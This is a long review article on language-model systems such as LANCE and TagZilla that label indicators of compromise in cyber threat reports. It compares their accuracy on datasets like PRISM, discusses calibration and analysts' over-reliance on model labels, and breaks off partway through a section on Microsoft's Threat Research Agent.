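In LANCE, IoC Searcher supplies a list of candidate indicators, and a language model only labels the strings on that list. An analyst then accepts or overrides the labels. *Revealing the True Indicators*, by Froudakis, Avgetidis and colleagues, is the latest version of the study that introduced LANCE. It covers IP addresses, domains, URLs and file hashes. It leaves out file paths, email addresses and other types, which are harder to verify in large numbers.

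### From candidates to labels

After IoC Searcher lists the candidates, a program cuts the report into segments of about 8,000 characters. Each segment starts halfway through the previous one, so any passage of up to about 4,000 characters appears whole in at least one segment. Froudakis and colleagues chose this size so that even if a segment contained only hashes, the model could repeat them all in one answer.

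For each segment, the model receives the text and a list of the candidates of one type found in it. The prompt tells the model to act as a cybersecurity analyst, defines "IoC" and "nonIoC", and warns of common mistakes, such as accepting a URL that contains a placeholder. It asks for a label and a reason for every candidate and forbids adding others. Froudakis and colleagues settled on their prompts after 27 rounds of tests on ten reports. At first they gave the model a whole report and asked about all types at once, but the answers were confused and inconsistent.

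Because the segments overlap, the model labels most candidates at least twice, and the program combines the labels by vote. Suppose a report mentions `updates.example.net` at character 10,000, in a sentence about a backdoor that connects to the domain, and again at character 30,000, in a bare list of links. Two segments contain the sentence and two contain the list. If the model labels the domain "IoC" in the first pair and "nonIoC" in the second, half the votes are for "IoC", and the outcome depends on the threshold. Froudakis and colleagues started with a threshold of 50% and adjusted it for each type of indicator. One weakness of voting is that the bare list counts as much as the sentence about the backdoor.

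The analyst sees the original report with a red box around every string labelled "IoC" and a green box around every other candidate. Hovering over a box shows the model's reason for the label. Double-clicking a box reverses the label everywhere the string occurs in the report.

### A fixed list or free extraction

This design should prevent almost all hallucinated indicators. The model writes out each string next to its label, so it could get a character of a hash wrong or make up a domain. But the program already has the exact strings from IoC Searcher, so it can attach each label to the original string and discard any line that doesn't match one. A copying error then leaves one candidate unlabelled instead of putting a wrong hash on a blocklist. In the main test, LANCE left 15 of 1,789 candidates unlabelled, which Froudakis and colleagues attribute to badly formed answers.

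*TagZilla* (Gomez and Caballero, 2026), a later system, also starts from IoC Searcher's list, but it queries the model about one candidate at a time and gives the candidate's position in the text. The model returns a class name and a reason, so it never has to copy the indicator. The drawback is that every candidate needs its own query.

Neither system can recover an indicator the patterns missed, because the model labels only what is on the list. IoC Searcher misses few indicators in readable text (9 of 517 in one test on ten reports), but it can miss those in screenshots and broken lines. The analyst may also overlook these, because the coloured boxes draw attention to the strings the patterns did find.

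A model that searches the report itself could in principle find these indicators, but in researchers' tests such models missed far more than the patterns do. Froudakis and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, the text of 50 reports and simply asked it to extract all the indicators, one type at a time. Its recall was 64%, so it missed about 500 of some 1,400 indicators. Its F1 was 66.9% overall, 51.7% on domains and 34.3% on URLs. LANCE, using the same model on the same reports, had an F1 of 97.6%.

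Newer work has run into the same problem. Gomez and Caballero briefly tried direct extraction and got lower recall, which they attributed to the model having "refused to be thorough". *A SoK for SoCs* (2026) tested three models on sandbox logs, which record what a suspicious file does when it runs in an isolated environment. The models found only 25% to 31% of 1,472 labelled indicators. A log had about 33 indicators on average, and a model typically returned about 10. Many of the 33 were nearly identical file paths from a single behaviour, so the models may have been giving examples where the researchers wanted a full list. Fixed rules extracted too much from these logs, and the most permissive set returned 15,019 strings that were not indicators.

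The fixed list accounts for only part of the gap between 66.9% and 97.6%. The simple request also lacked the segments, definitions and warnings that Froudakis and colleagues had refined over 27 rounds. Their ground truth favours the list because it contains only strings that IoC Searcher had found. A real indicator that the patterns missed and GPT-4o found would count as an error.

### The PRISM dataset

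That ground truth is PRISM, a public set of 1,774 labelled candidates from 50 threat reports. The reports date from April 2023 to November 2024, and each has fewer than 30 pages and more than five candidates. All of them also appear on AlienVault's sharing platform, which allowed a comparison with the platform.

Five junior analysts, all PhD students specialising in cybersecurity, did most of the labelling. Two of them labelled each report independently, using only its text. For 25 of the reports, they saw the candidates in neutral blue boxes with no labels. For the other 25, they saw LANCE's labels and reasons and were asked to correct the errors.

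If LANCE and both juniors agreed on every candidate in a report, their labels became final. Otherwise, a senior analyst with seven years of threat-hunting experience relabelled the whole report. This happened for 15 of the unaided reports and 9 of the assisted ones.

| Type | Malicious | Benign | Share malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | 709 | 4 | 99% |
| IP address | 155 | 3 | 98% |
| URL | 256 | 110 | 70% |
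| Domain | 281 | 256 | 52% |
| All | 1,401 | 373 | 79% |

Nearly all the hashes and IP addresses in these reports are malicious, so a model has little to judge. On PRISM, a rule that labels every candidate malicious would get a precision of 79%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 88%. That F1 is well above the 66.9% GPT-4o gets with the simple request, so it is the useful baseline for LANCE.

### What the model adds

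Froudakis and colleagues compared LANCE with other automatic ways of labelling the same candidates. One used pattern matching with a filter modelled on GoodFATR's, and another used AlienVault's own list of indicators for each report. They also looked up each candidate on VirusTotal, an online service that reports how many security vendors flag a file, URL, domain or IP address. They tried two thresholds, calling a candidate malicious if at least one vendor flagged it or if at least five did.

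| Method | Candidates without a label | F1, IP addresses | F1, hashes | F1, URLs | F1, domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns and filter | 0 | 99.4% | 99.7% | 83.5% | 68.7% |
| AlienVault | 653 | 94.2% | 80.2% | 39.4% | 82.1% |
| VirusTotal, one vendor | 287 | 96.0% | 80.5% | 91.1% | 88.8% |
| VirusTotal, five vendors | 287 | 67.0% | 76.9% | 87.8% | 80.2% |
| LANCE | 15 | 98.4% | 99.8% | 98.1% | 91.3% |

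LANCE scores best on URLs and domains. It ties with pattern matching on hashes and does slightly worse on IP addresses, because it wrongly labelled about five malicious addresses benign. A team could therefore skip the model for hashes and IP addresses in reports like these without getting worse results.

Across all four types, LANCE's scores imply about 48 false positives, compared with 373 for the rule that accepts everything. Domains account for about 37 of the 48, and for about 14 of the 21 malicious candidates that LANCE labelled benign.

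The filter in this comparison was weak. Its precision on domains was 52%, the same as the share of malicious domains among the candidates, so it seems to have removed almost none of the 256 benign ones. Gomez and Caballero later built a filter from lists of popular domains, email providers and hosting services, and ran it on PRISM. It recognised 55% of the benign strings without using any context, and removed only four that PRISM labels malicious, two of which they think are benign. LANCE's lead over a good filter is therefore smaller than the table suggests. It still has a lead because the other 45% included file names that look like domains, such as `framework.py`, which a filter can't recognise from a list.

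LANCE's performance depended on the model. Froudakis and colleagues ran the same prompts with four other models on the 25 unaided reports, where LANCE's labels had not influenced the juniors. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash matched GPT-4o with an F1 of 98%. Three models that anyone can download did worse, with Gemma 3 scoring 92%, Nvidia's Nemotron 85% and Llama 3.3 83%. Llama found only 35% of the malicious URLs. Froudakis and colleagues had tuned the prompts on GPT-4o, so the other models might have done better with prompts tuned for them.

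All these models are now old, and a small one is enough today. Gomez and Caballero scored 98% on PRISM with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI that runs on a single graphics card. Their score averages the results for malicious and benign candidates, so it isn't strictly comparable with LANCE's 97.6%, but it shows that the method doesn't depend on one company's model.

### VirusTotal and AlienVault as sources of labels

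Looking up a candidate on VirusTotal doesn't require reading the report it came from, and more than a third of the extraction studies that Froudakis and colleagues reviewed had used VirusTotal to create or check their labels. But it had no record of 287 of the 1,789 candidates, or 16%. The comparison counted these as benign, although a missing record isn't evidence that a candidate is either benign or malicious.

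VirusTotal did worst on hashes, identifying only 67% of the malicious ones even when a detection by one vendor was enough to count. It has no record of a hash until somebody submits the file, and malware built for a few victims may never be submitted. But a threat report often comes from the people who found the file.

Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real indicators. With a threshold of five vendors, precision on domains rises from 83% to 89%, while recall falls from 96% to 73%. For IP addresses, recall drops to 50%. No single threshold is right for every type of indicator, and the studies that used VirusTotal chose different ones.

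AlienVault's list had no label for 37% of the candidates and contained only about a quarter of the malicious URLs. Its precision on hashes was 69%, mainly because it includes many hashes that aren't in the reports. For example, if a report gives a file's SHA-1 hash, AlienVault may add its SHA-256 hash. Such an entry can be correct and useful, but nobody can check it against the report.

Tools trained on poor labels also perform worse. Froudakis and colleagues trained IoCMiner, an older classifier, on 450 other reports. Its F1 on PRISM was 82% with labels from LANCE, compared with 75% with labels from VirusTotal at a threshold of one vendor and 73% at a threshold of five.

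### When attackers use somebody else's website

One PRISM report describes attackers who broke into legitimate websites, including `abert-online[.]de`, and used them as command-and-control servers for the JackalControl malware. The senior analyst labelled the full URLs on these sites malicious and the bare domains benign. LANCE labelled the domains malicious too, so the domains count as false positives.

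The model correctly gave as its reason for the label that the domain was a legitimate website that attackers had compromised and used as a command-and-control server. The only dispute is whether such a domain is an indicator of compromise.

Gomez and Caballero sided with the model. They list 26 domains, including `abert-online[.]de`, that PRISM labels benign but at least four VirusTotal vendors flag, and they consider these domains very likely malicious. However, a vendor may have good reason to flag a hacked site regardless of who owns it, so the flags don't settle the question. *TagZilla* itself treats a domain as generally belonging to whoever registered it, which in this case is the victim.

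Froudakis and colleagues accept both answers, depending on what the defender wants to do. Suppose attackers have hacked the website of a bakery, `bakery.example`, and their malware fetches commands from `bakery.example/img/a.php`:

| Task | Useful entry | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Block at the DNS resolver | The domain, if nobody needs the bakery | The resolver sees only domain names |
| Block at a web proxy that reads full addresses | The URL | Customers can still order bread |
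| Search old DNS logs | The domain, with dates | The logs contain no URLs |
| Track the attackers' own servers over years | Neither | The bakery will clean up its site |

The labels "IoC" and "nonIoC" alone can't express this. Froudakis and colleagues recommend defining the two labels for each task and showing analysts the definitions. Adding a third label, for legitimate sites that attackers have compromised, would be even more useful because the same extraction could then serve all four tasks. The reason in the model's output for `abert-online[.]de` suggests that the model can already distinguish these sites.

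The definition also has a large effect on the score. LANCE labelled about 304 domains malicious, and PRISM's labels agreed on about 267 of them, a precision of 88%. If the 304 included all 26 of Gomez and Caballero's domains, and PRISM had also labelled those 26 malicious, about 293 would be correct and precision would be about 96%.

Other errors on domains were plain mistakes. GPT-4o often labelled malicious subdomains of Firebase, a Google platform where anyone can host an application, as benign, apparently because it relied on the name rather than the report. gpt-oss-20b made the opposite mistake with `download.cnet.com`, a well-known software site, labelling it malicious because attackers had placed infected programs there.

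LANCE also tended to label `www.domain.com` benign and `domain.com` malicious in the same report. Its reason for the `www.` label was often that the domain was malicious, which contradicted the label. An analyst who reads the reason can catch this, and so can a program that compares the labels for the two domains.

### How far to trust the scores

The senior analyst saw only 24 of the 50 reports. In the other 26, LANCE and both juniors agreed on everything, so LANCE's labels count as correct there, and any error that all three made is part of the ground truth.

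Such errors do occur. In the assisted reports, LANCE and the juniors disagreed on only about 3% of the 248 domains, or roughly 7, but LANCE's scores imply that about 34 of its domain labels differ from the final ones. The senior analyst must therefore have reversed about 27 labels on which the model and both juniors had agreed. The senior saw those labels only because something else in the same report was in dispute. Many of the domains were probably compromised websites like the bakery's, since Froudakis and colleagues say that ambiguous legitimate domains were concentrated in the assisted reports. If the 16 assisted reports that the senior analyst never opened contain more such websites, PRISM labels the same kind of domain benign in one report and malicious in another.

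The problem is less serious in the unaided reports, because the juniors chose their labels without seeing LANCE's. An answer that two people and a model reach independently is more likely to be right. LANCE's F1 on these reports was 98%, so its high overall score doesn't come from juniors copying its answers.

Froudakis and colleagues also tested LANCE on ten further reports, whose indicators they extracted and labelled by hand. Recall was 100%, but precision was 88% overall and 73% on URLs. IoC Searcher alone had a precision of 76% on the same reports. LANCE therefore removed a little over half of the false positives in this test, compared with 87% in PRISM. With only ten reports, a single one with many awkward URLs could account for much of the difference.

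Gomez and Caballero provide contrary evidence. Two analysts labelled 1,534 candidates in 100 reports from the text alone and resolved their disagreements through discussion. gpt-oss-20b then sorted the candidates into malicious strings, benign ones and false matches with an F1 of 99%. Neither this test nor PRISM can show what the patterns missed, since both contain labels only for strings that IoC Searcher found.

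### Time saved and over-trust

With LANCE's labels, the junior analysts spent 43% less time per report, by both the mean and the median. Some of this may be because the assisted and unaided reports were different, though the assisted ones had only 6% fewer candidates, too few to explain much. Practice may also have helped if the juniors did the unaided reports first.

The time saved comes from the labels alone, because the unaided juniors also had the candidates highlighted for them. A team that now searches reports by eye might save more. But the assisted task was designed to require less work. Juniors only had to correct wrong labels instead of choosing one for every candidate, so an analyst could have finished fastest by accepting every label without reading.

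Froudakis and colleagues conclude that assistance made the juniors more accurate. Yet their F1 was 97% in both passes. With assistance, recall rose from 97% to 99% and precision fell from 97% to 95%. The change is much larger for domains:

| Precision on domains | Unaided reports | Assisted reports |
|---|---|---|
| LANCE | 96% | 77% |
| Junior analysts | 91% | 78% |

When the juniors could see LANCE's labels, their precision was almost the same as LANCE's. One explanation is that they trusted the labels too much. Another is that the assisted reports contained more hacked legitimate websites, which the juniors would have labelled malicious anyway. Both may be true, and the experiment can't separate them because no report went through both passes.

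Research on other tasks gives reason to suspect that analysts will trust LANCE too much. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. In aviation and monitoring tasks, people have both followed wrong advice and overlooked problems that the system didn't flag. An analyst using LANCE could similarly accept a wrong red box or miss an indicator that has no box. The report adds that the bias seems to vary in strength with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

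The closest experiment is in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025). The researchers paid 410 online workers to label the themes in quotations from community discussions, with or without a language model's suggestions. The suggestions strongly influenced the workers' labels. Workers who saw them were no faster, but in most comparisons they were more confident. When the researchers used the assisted labels as ground truth, the model's measured performance rose. The effect may be weaker for security analysts deciding whether a report calls a URL malicious, because the themes were a matter of interpretation and the workers were not experts. But how to label a hacked website is also a matter of interpretation.

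According to the research that *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises, explanations can increase over-reliance, but they reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. LANCE makes checking its labels fairly easy because the analyst sees the reason for each label next to the passage it refers to. Checking is harder when the hashes are in an appendix and the text explaining them is twenty pages earlier.

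Asking people to decide before they see the machine's answer also reduces over-reliance. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of how people and models label text, revealed the model's labels only after the annotators had made their own. In LANCE, doing this for every candidate would use up much of the time saved. Limiting it to domains and URLs would exempt the half of the candidates in PRISM that have very few errors. A team could also hide the labels on a random sample of domains and compare the analysts' answers there with those elsewhere. If analysts agree with the model much more often when they can see its labels, they are probably not checking the labels properly.

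People who work in security operations share this concern, and in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) they ranked over-reliance on language models above hallucination. The study proposes comparing senior and junior analysts under time pressure, with and without a model's help. For LANCE, such a test would give every report to some analysts with labels and to others without. It should include professionals as well as students, because professionals might be quicker to doubt a wrong label but might also work faster unaided, and so save less than 43% of their time.

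## Full-length reports read by a model alone: accuracy, repeatability and confidence

In LANCE, patterns find the strings, a model labels them and an analyst checks the labels. A team could instead give a model the whole report, without pattern matching, and use its output unchecked. Mezzi, Massacci and Tuma (2025) tested this approach on 350 reports in *Large Language Models Are Unreliable for Cyber Threat Intelligence* and concluded that models were not ready for the task.

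### 350 reports and three models from 2024

The reports describe campaigns that 86 hacking groups launched between 2008 and 2020. They average 3,009 words, and the longest has 21,569. Mezzi and colleagues gave them to OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Mistral Large 2, and asked for four things:

- the name of the group
- the campaign, meaning the group's name together with the date the attacks began
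- the software vulnerabilities that the attackers exploited, which have catalogue numbers such as CVE-2014-6321
- the attack vector, or how the attackers got in, chosen from a fixed list that includes phishing attachments

None of these is a domain, an IP address or a hash, so the study measures how well a model extracts the context that indicators of compromise need, such as who was attacking and when, rather than the indicators themselves.

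| | GPT-4o | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral Large 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group name, precision and recall | 87% | 89% | 89% |
| Campaign, precision and recall | 72% | 77% | 74% |
| Vulnerabilities, precision | 67% | 69% | 72% |
| Vulnerabilities, recall | 87% | 90% | 90% |
| Attack vector, precision | 53% | 68% | 67% |
| Attack vector, recall | 75% | 74% | 83% |

A campaign counts as correct only if both the name and the date are right. The scores therefore imply that when a model had the right group, it had the right starting date about 85% of the time. An analyst relying on these dates would start a log search at the wrong time for roughly one report in seven.

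A recall of 90% on vulnerabilities is not impressive, because all CVE numbers have the same form and the pattern `CVE-\d{4}-\d{4,}` finds every one that a report prints in readable text. The pattern can't identify which ones the attackers used, but the models weren't good at this either, and about a third of the numbers they returned were wrong. Mezzi and colleagues didn't test using a pattern to list the numbers and the model only to pick out those the attackers used.

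When the models had only each group's name and a description, without a report, their recall on vulnerabilities was between 6% and 17%. Nearly everything they got right in the main test therefore came from reading the report.

The researchers also tried to improve the results with few-shot prompting, which adds solved examples to the instructions, and fine-tuning, which continues a model's training on labelled reports. They used 70% of the reports for this and tested on the remaining 30%, about 105 reports.

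Mezzi and colleagues conclude that neither method helps much, but the examples raised F1 on vulnerabilities from 76% to 82% for GPT-4o, from 78% to 81% for Gemini and from 80% to 85% for Mistral. On group names, the models lost 3 to 7 points. In a test of this size, seven points correspond to about seven reports, so some of these changes may be due to chance.

Fine-tuning lowered most scores. GPT-4o's score on group names, for example, fell from 87% to 68%. But Gemini's F1 on attack vectors rose from 71% to 87%. In the published results after fine-tuning, GPT-4o and Mistral have exactly the same precision, recall and F1 on all four items. Two models from different companies are unlikely to get identical results, so one set of numbers may be an accidental copy of the other.

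### Report length as a cause of error

Mezzi and colleagues argue that earlier studies got high scores because they used short texts. Three such studies had precision of 83% to 89% on inputs averaging 18 to 106 words. On full reports, which were at least 28 times as long, precision was 76%.

Their explanation is that a full report contains more details that a model can confuse. A report on one campaign may also mention other groups that used the same method, or older attacks by the same group. Gomez and Caballero give an example from a report on the ProSpy spyware. One paragraph names a domain that distributed ProSpy and another that a different program, Dracarys, used in 2022. Both domains are malicious, but a model asked to list ProSpy's domains should return only the first.

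Length is a plausible explanation, but the evidence for it is thin. The earlier studies differed not only in length but also in the models, the data and what they asked for. Mezzi and colleagues compared lengths directly in only one case, in which a model answered perfectly from one paragraph but added wrong groups and dates when given the whole report. A proper test would put the same passage into texts of different lengths and ask the same question each time. SCRIPTIOC-BENCH, a test on 634 malicious scripts, raises the question of whether length also matters for code.

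Long texts also seem to reduce accuracy less when the question is narrow. Gomez and Caballero's model received the report's text in every query but judged only one candidate indicator at a time, and its F1 was 99%.

### Repeating the same question

A model may give different answers to the same question. Mezzi and colleagues warn that an analyst who asks twice could patch two different vulnerabilities. They measured this variation by running each task ten times with the same random seed and a temperature of zero, the setting at which a model always picks the most probable next token.

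They then calculated an interval for each average score by bootstrapping, which means repeatedly drawing a random sample from the ten scores, with replacement, and averaging it. The interval runs from the 5th to the 95th percentile of these averages.

For extraction, Mezzi and colleagues report that the intervals are at most 0.02 wide, but one printed interval runs from 0.71 to 0.74. With few-shot prompts, none is wider than 0.01. A score that varies by 0.01 or 0.02 is fairly stable, although they call the models inconsistent because of these intervals.

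The intervals may not show some inconsistency, however, because they describe overall scores rather than individual answers. Suppose the first run finds a vulnerability in one report and misses one in another, and the second run does the reverse. The two runs disagree about both reports but have the same recall. A better measure of consistency would be the share of answers that stay the same between runs.

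Scores may also change more between sessions. GPT-4o with examples scored 72% on campaigns in the main test, but its interval from the ten runs is 69% to 70%. The variation among those runs can't explain the gap.

Repeated runs can also be used to filter a model's output. *A SoK for SoCs*, the 2026 test on sandbox logs, ran every log through each model three times and kept only the strings that appeared in at least two runs. If a model returns a string with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent, the string is kept with probability 3*p*² − 2*p*³. Keeping every string that appeared at least once would make that probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³.

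| Chance of appearing in one run | In at least two of three | In at least one of three |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, such as an occasional invention | 0.7% | 14% |
| 30%, such as an indicator that is easy to overlook | 22% | 66% |
| 90%, such as an obvious indicator | 97% | 99.9% |

The vote removes nearly all the indicators that the model occasionally invents, but it also removes most real indicators that the model finds less than half the time. This may be one reason recall on the sandbox logs was only 25% to 31%. For a hunt, it would make more sense to keep everything and have a program delete the strings that don't occur in the source.

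### Confidence and calibration

A program can multiply the probabilities of all the tokens in an answer to get a confidence score. A team without labelled data might use this score to decide which answers to accept automatically. That is safe only if the model is calibrated, which means that of all the answers it gives with 90% confidence, 90% are correct, and likewise at every other level:

P(correct | confidence = *p*) = *p*

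Suppose a model returns 100 domains. The pipeline puts every domain with a confidence above 90% on the blocklist and sends the others to an analyst.

| Average confidence | Domains | Correct if the model is calibrated | Actually correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80 | 76 | 60 |
| 60% | 20 | 12 | 12 |

The team expects 4 wrong domains on the blocklist and gets 20. The analyst could have caught them, but sees only the 20 low-confidence domains, which contain 8 errors. Underconfidence can instead cause the team to lose real indicators. If 18 of the 20 low-confidence domains were correct and the pipeline discarded them all, the team would lose those 18.

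The expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, weighted by group size. In this example it is 0.8 × |0.95 − 0.75| + 0.2 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.16.

Mezzi and colleagues measured GPT-4o's calibration error without examples in the prompt as 0.13 for attack vectors, 0.16 for group names, 0.25 for campaigns and 0.28 for vulnerabilities. GPT-4o was right about 72% of the campaigns, so if the calibration error there came entirely from overconfidence, its average confidence was about 97%. Few-shot prompts made its answers on vulnerabilities more accurate but raised their calibration error to 0.35. Fine-tuning reduced the calibration error for vulnerabilities to 0.18 but almost doubled it for campaigns, to 0.48.

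These numbers are a good reason not to take GPT-4o's confidence at face value. They don't show that other models have the same problem, because GPT-4o was the only one of the three closed models whose token probabilities the researchers could access.

A badly calibrated score can still be useful if it ranks correct answers above wrong ones. In the example, the 60 correct domains might have a confidence of 96% and the 20 wrong ones 92%. The average would still be 95%, but a threshold of 94% would separate them. A team can find a threshold by labelling a few hundred of the model's answers and checking how accurate they are at each confidence level. It should repeat the check whenever it changes the model or the prompt, since both few-shot prompts and fine-tuning changed GPT-4o's calibration.

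### Web pages with IP addresses and domains

In *Proactively Detecting Threats*, Chawla and Prasad (2026) tested models on actual indicators. They collected 479 web pages from 15 publishers of threat reports and used patterns to find 2,658 candidates: 1,445 domains, 711 IPv4 addresses and 502 IPv6 addresses. They left out hashes because patterns find these with almost no false positives.

The models judged only 303 of the candidates (187 domains and 116 ordinary IP addresses). Chawla and Prasad considered 251 of these malicious, based on the page and on databases such as VirusTotal. For each candidate, a model received the page's full text and had to say, true or false, whether the candidate was an indicator of compromise. The models worked without LANCE's segments and votes and without an analyst.

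The percentages below follow from their counts. The first row is a rule that accepts every candidate.

| | Benign accepted, of 52 | Malicious rejected, of 251 | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 52 | 0 | 83% | 91% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 | 0 | 96% | 98% |
| Llama 70B | 18 | 0 | 93% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 16 | 5 | 94% | 96% |
| Qwen3 32B | 51 | 12 | 82% | 88% |
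| Llama 8B | 23 | 37 | 90% | 88% |
| Qwen3 30B | 31 | 81 | 85% | 75% |

Three of the six models had a lower F1 than the simple rule. Qwen3 32B accepted all but one of the benign candidates and rejected 12 malicious ones, so it was worse than using no model. Even the best model accepted 11 of the 52 benign candidates.

The 350-report study also tested Gemini 1.5 Pro, which found 90% of the vulnerabilities with 69% precision. In this test, it found all the malicious candidates with 96% precision. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, partly because most candidates in this test were malicious anyway. Still, it did far better when it judged one string at a time than when it compiled the list itself.

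Many of the errors concerned domains. Models accepted as indicators a GitHub page for a tool called TrueSightKiller and a file on `abuse.ch`, the website of an organisation that tracks malware. Chawla and Prasad suspect that words like "killer" and "abuse", as well as the context, influenced the models. Gemini also accepted a URL with placeholders for the server's address and port.

Another error was the address `185.156.173[.]99`, which appeared in the title of an article about a different attack, listed under further reading. Chawla and Prasad count it as benign because the page doesn't present it as a sign of compromise. But according to that title, the address had been sending out a banking trojan, so a defender might want to look into it anyway.

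### Newer models and training

The models in the 350-report study are now several generations old. Later tests give a better idea of what models can do, although they measure different things.

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests understanding of threat reports instead of extraction. The researchers wrote 588 multiple-choice questions about 45 reports, largely with the help of language models, and experts checked the questions. Each question has up to six options, and a model gets credit only if it selects every correct option and no others. Models that saw the reports as page images answered 43% to 53% of the questions correctly, while guessing would give about 2%.

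This scoring understates the models' accuracy on single facts. A model that has an independent 89% chance of judging each of six options correctly gets the whole question right only about half the time (0.89⁶). "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, gained much less than they do in mathematics and coding.

The models scored 5 to 10 points higher with extracted text than with page images. But on one question that depended on a screenshot containing QR codes, all six models answered correctly from the images and only one did from the text. When they received both, three got it wrong. If a report has indicators in its screenshots, processing the images separately may therefore be safer than adding them to the text.

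Alam, Piplai and colleagues (2026), in *Minerva*, tried to improve small open models by training them on 16 tasks whose answers a program can check, such as finding the standard category for a described vulnerability. The model wrote eight answers to each question, the program scored them, and the training made answers with above-average scores more likely. If all eight scored zero, the model had nothing to learn from, so when none of the answers was fully correct, Alam and colleagues showed the model the solution and asked for reasoning that led to it. They filtered out bad reasoning and trained the model to produce the rest without seeing the solution.

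None of the 16 tasks involved labelling indicators, but Alam and colleagues included LANCE's task among their tests:

| Model | Before training | Ordinary training with a checking program | Full Minerva method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.2 | 86.2 | 84.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77.8 | 70.6 | 82.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.1 | 66.1 | 74.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 18.0 | 58.2 | 56.7 |

Some of the Qwen models' improvement probably comes from better formatting. They started as base models, which are not trained to follow instructions, and the test counts an unreadable answer as empty. The final scores are also low. If they are averages of F1 over the four types of indicator, a rule that accepts every candidate in PRISM would score about 87, higher than any of these models. Training helped less reliably when a model had to find names and other items in the text itself. The full method changed Llama 3.1 8B's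 scores on three such tests by less than one point.

Gomez and Caballero got much better results from gpt-oss-20b without any extra training. Besides sorting the candidates, the model named the hacking group or malware family behind each indicator with an F1 of 94%. This is harder than naming one group per report, since 18 of their 100 reports contained indicators from several groups or families. Google's smaller gemma4-e4b sorted the candidates nearly as well, with an F1 of 97%, but scored only 73% on naming the group or family. A small model may therefore be good enough to filter a list of indicators but not to attribute them.

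Open-ended extraction remained difficult for much larger models in 2026. In *A SoK for SoCs*, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open model GLM 5.2 had this low recall, with precision of 78%, 71% and 51%. They tended to report strings that looked malicious and overlook ordinary-looking indicators, such as a file in a legitimate program's folder that the malware had changed. To recognise such a file as an indicator, a model has to trace it back to the process that changed it, which is hard to do in one pass through thousands of events. The researchers expect better results if a model works through a log in smaller parts, proposes candidates and then verifies them, and attaches the supporting events to each one.

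## Microsoft's threat research workflow

Microsoft's threat intelligence staff already use a system, the Threat Research Agent, that proposes indicators and then checks them. *CyberThreat-Eval* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes this system and introduces a benchmark built from the same team's daily work. The tests described so far used preselected texts. In Microsoft's workflow, a model also selects which texts are worth reading, and it can make mistakes at that earlier stage too.

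### From article to report

A crawler first collects articles. In the first stage, triage, analysts reject unhelpful articles and prioritize the remaining incidents. In the second, deep search, they follow the article's links and look for other accounts of the same incident. Drafting, the third stage, runs alongside the search. Analysts write a report from the first article, add what they find, and stop when new searches add nothing of substance. In a survey of the team, analysts said one incident usually takes several hours.

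Indicator extraction is part of the drafting stage, so it depends on the other two stages, triage and deep search. If triage rejects an article, the extractor never processes its indicators. If deep search finds only news stories, there may be no hashes to extract, because journalists often leave out the technical appendix.

| Stage | Task for the model | Test data |
|---|---|---|
| Triage | Accept or reject an article, then set a priority | 488 articles |
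| Deep search | Find more about the same incident | 55 starting articles |
| Drafting | Extract indicators | 1,310 indicators |
| Drafting | Map behaviour to attack techniques | 1,565 technique labels |
| Drafting | Describe the attackers and how the attack worked | 412 articles |

Chen and colleagues tested GPT-4o, the small reasoning model o3-mini, and versions of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini that they had fine-tuned on Microsoft's own security data. All four date from 2024 or early 2025. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of the field, rates the benchmark as the most realistic of those it covers, but notes that all the material comes from one organisation, which has published only part of its experts' criteria. Microsoft's analysts might reject an article that a hospital needs.

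### Triage accepts too much

A model should accept an article that contains enough information about a threat for an analyst to use. Chen and colleagues tested this twice, once with a short description of each incident and once with the full article. The recall scores imply that the experts considered 99 of the 488 articles relevant, and the counts below are calculated from that figure.

| Model | Accepted from description | Relevant ones lost | Precision | Accepted from full article | Relevant ones lost | Precision |
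|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 273 | 1 | 36% | 326 | 0 | 30% |
| o3-mini | 226 | 9 | 40% | 242 | 7 | 38% |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned | 286 | 2 | 34% | 357 | 2 | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 279 | 2 | 35% | 334 | 0 | 30% |

A rule that accepts every article would get 20% precision, so these scores are better than they look. Using the descriptions, GPT-4o discarded 214 of the 389 irrelevant articles and only one relevant one. o3-mini discarded 253 irrelevant articles and nine relevant ones. GPT-4o's result is probably better for a team that wants the indicators, because an analyst can close an irrelevant article after a paragraph but won't see a rejected one, though a search that starts from another article on the same incident may still find it.

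All four models accepted more articles, with lower precision, when they read the full text instead of a description. This fits Mezzi and colleagues' view that longer inputs cause more errors, and the models, incidents and question were the same both times. But length wasn't the only difference, because the descriptions were already limited to the main facts, while the full articles contained more details that a model could mistake for useful intelligence.

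Priorities run from 1, the most urgent, to 5. Chen and colleagues derive them from a table of threats and targets, in which a phishing campaign against several countries gets a 1 and a defaced website usually gets a 3. The models matched the experts' priority 55% to 60% of the time. On average, their numbers were about half a point higher than the experts', so they seem to have treated incidents as less urgent.

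In deep search, GPT-4o found an average of 3.5 pages with additional information per incident, and o3-mini found 3.0. The fine-tuned models found fewer than 0.4. Another language model classified the pages, and any new fact counted as additional information, including a date or a piece of background, so the scores don't show how often the search found a new indicator.

### Extraction: precision, time and the missing recall

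| Model | Precision | Time for the whole test | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 580 seconds | 339,080 |
| o3-mini | 85% | 7,535 seconds | 448,152 |
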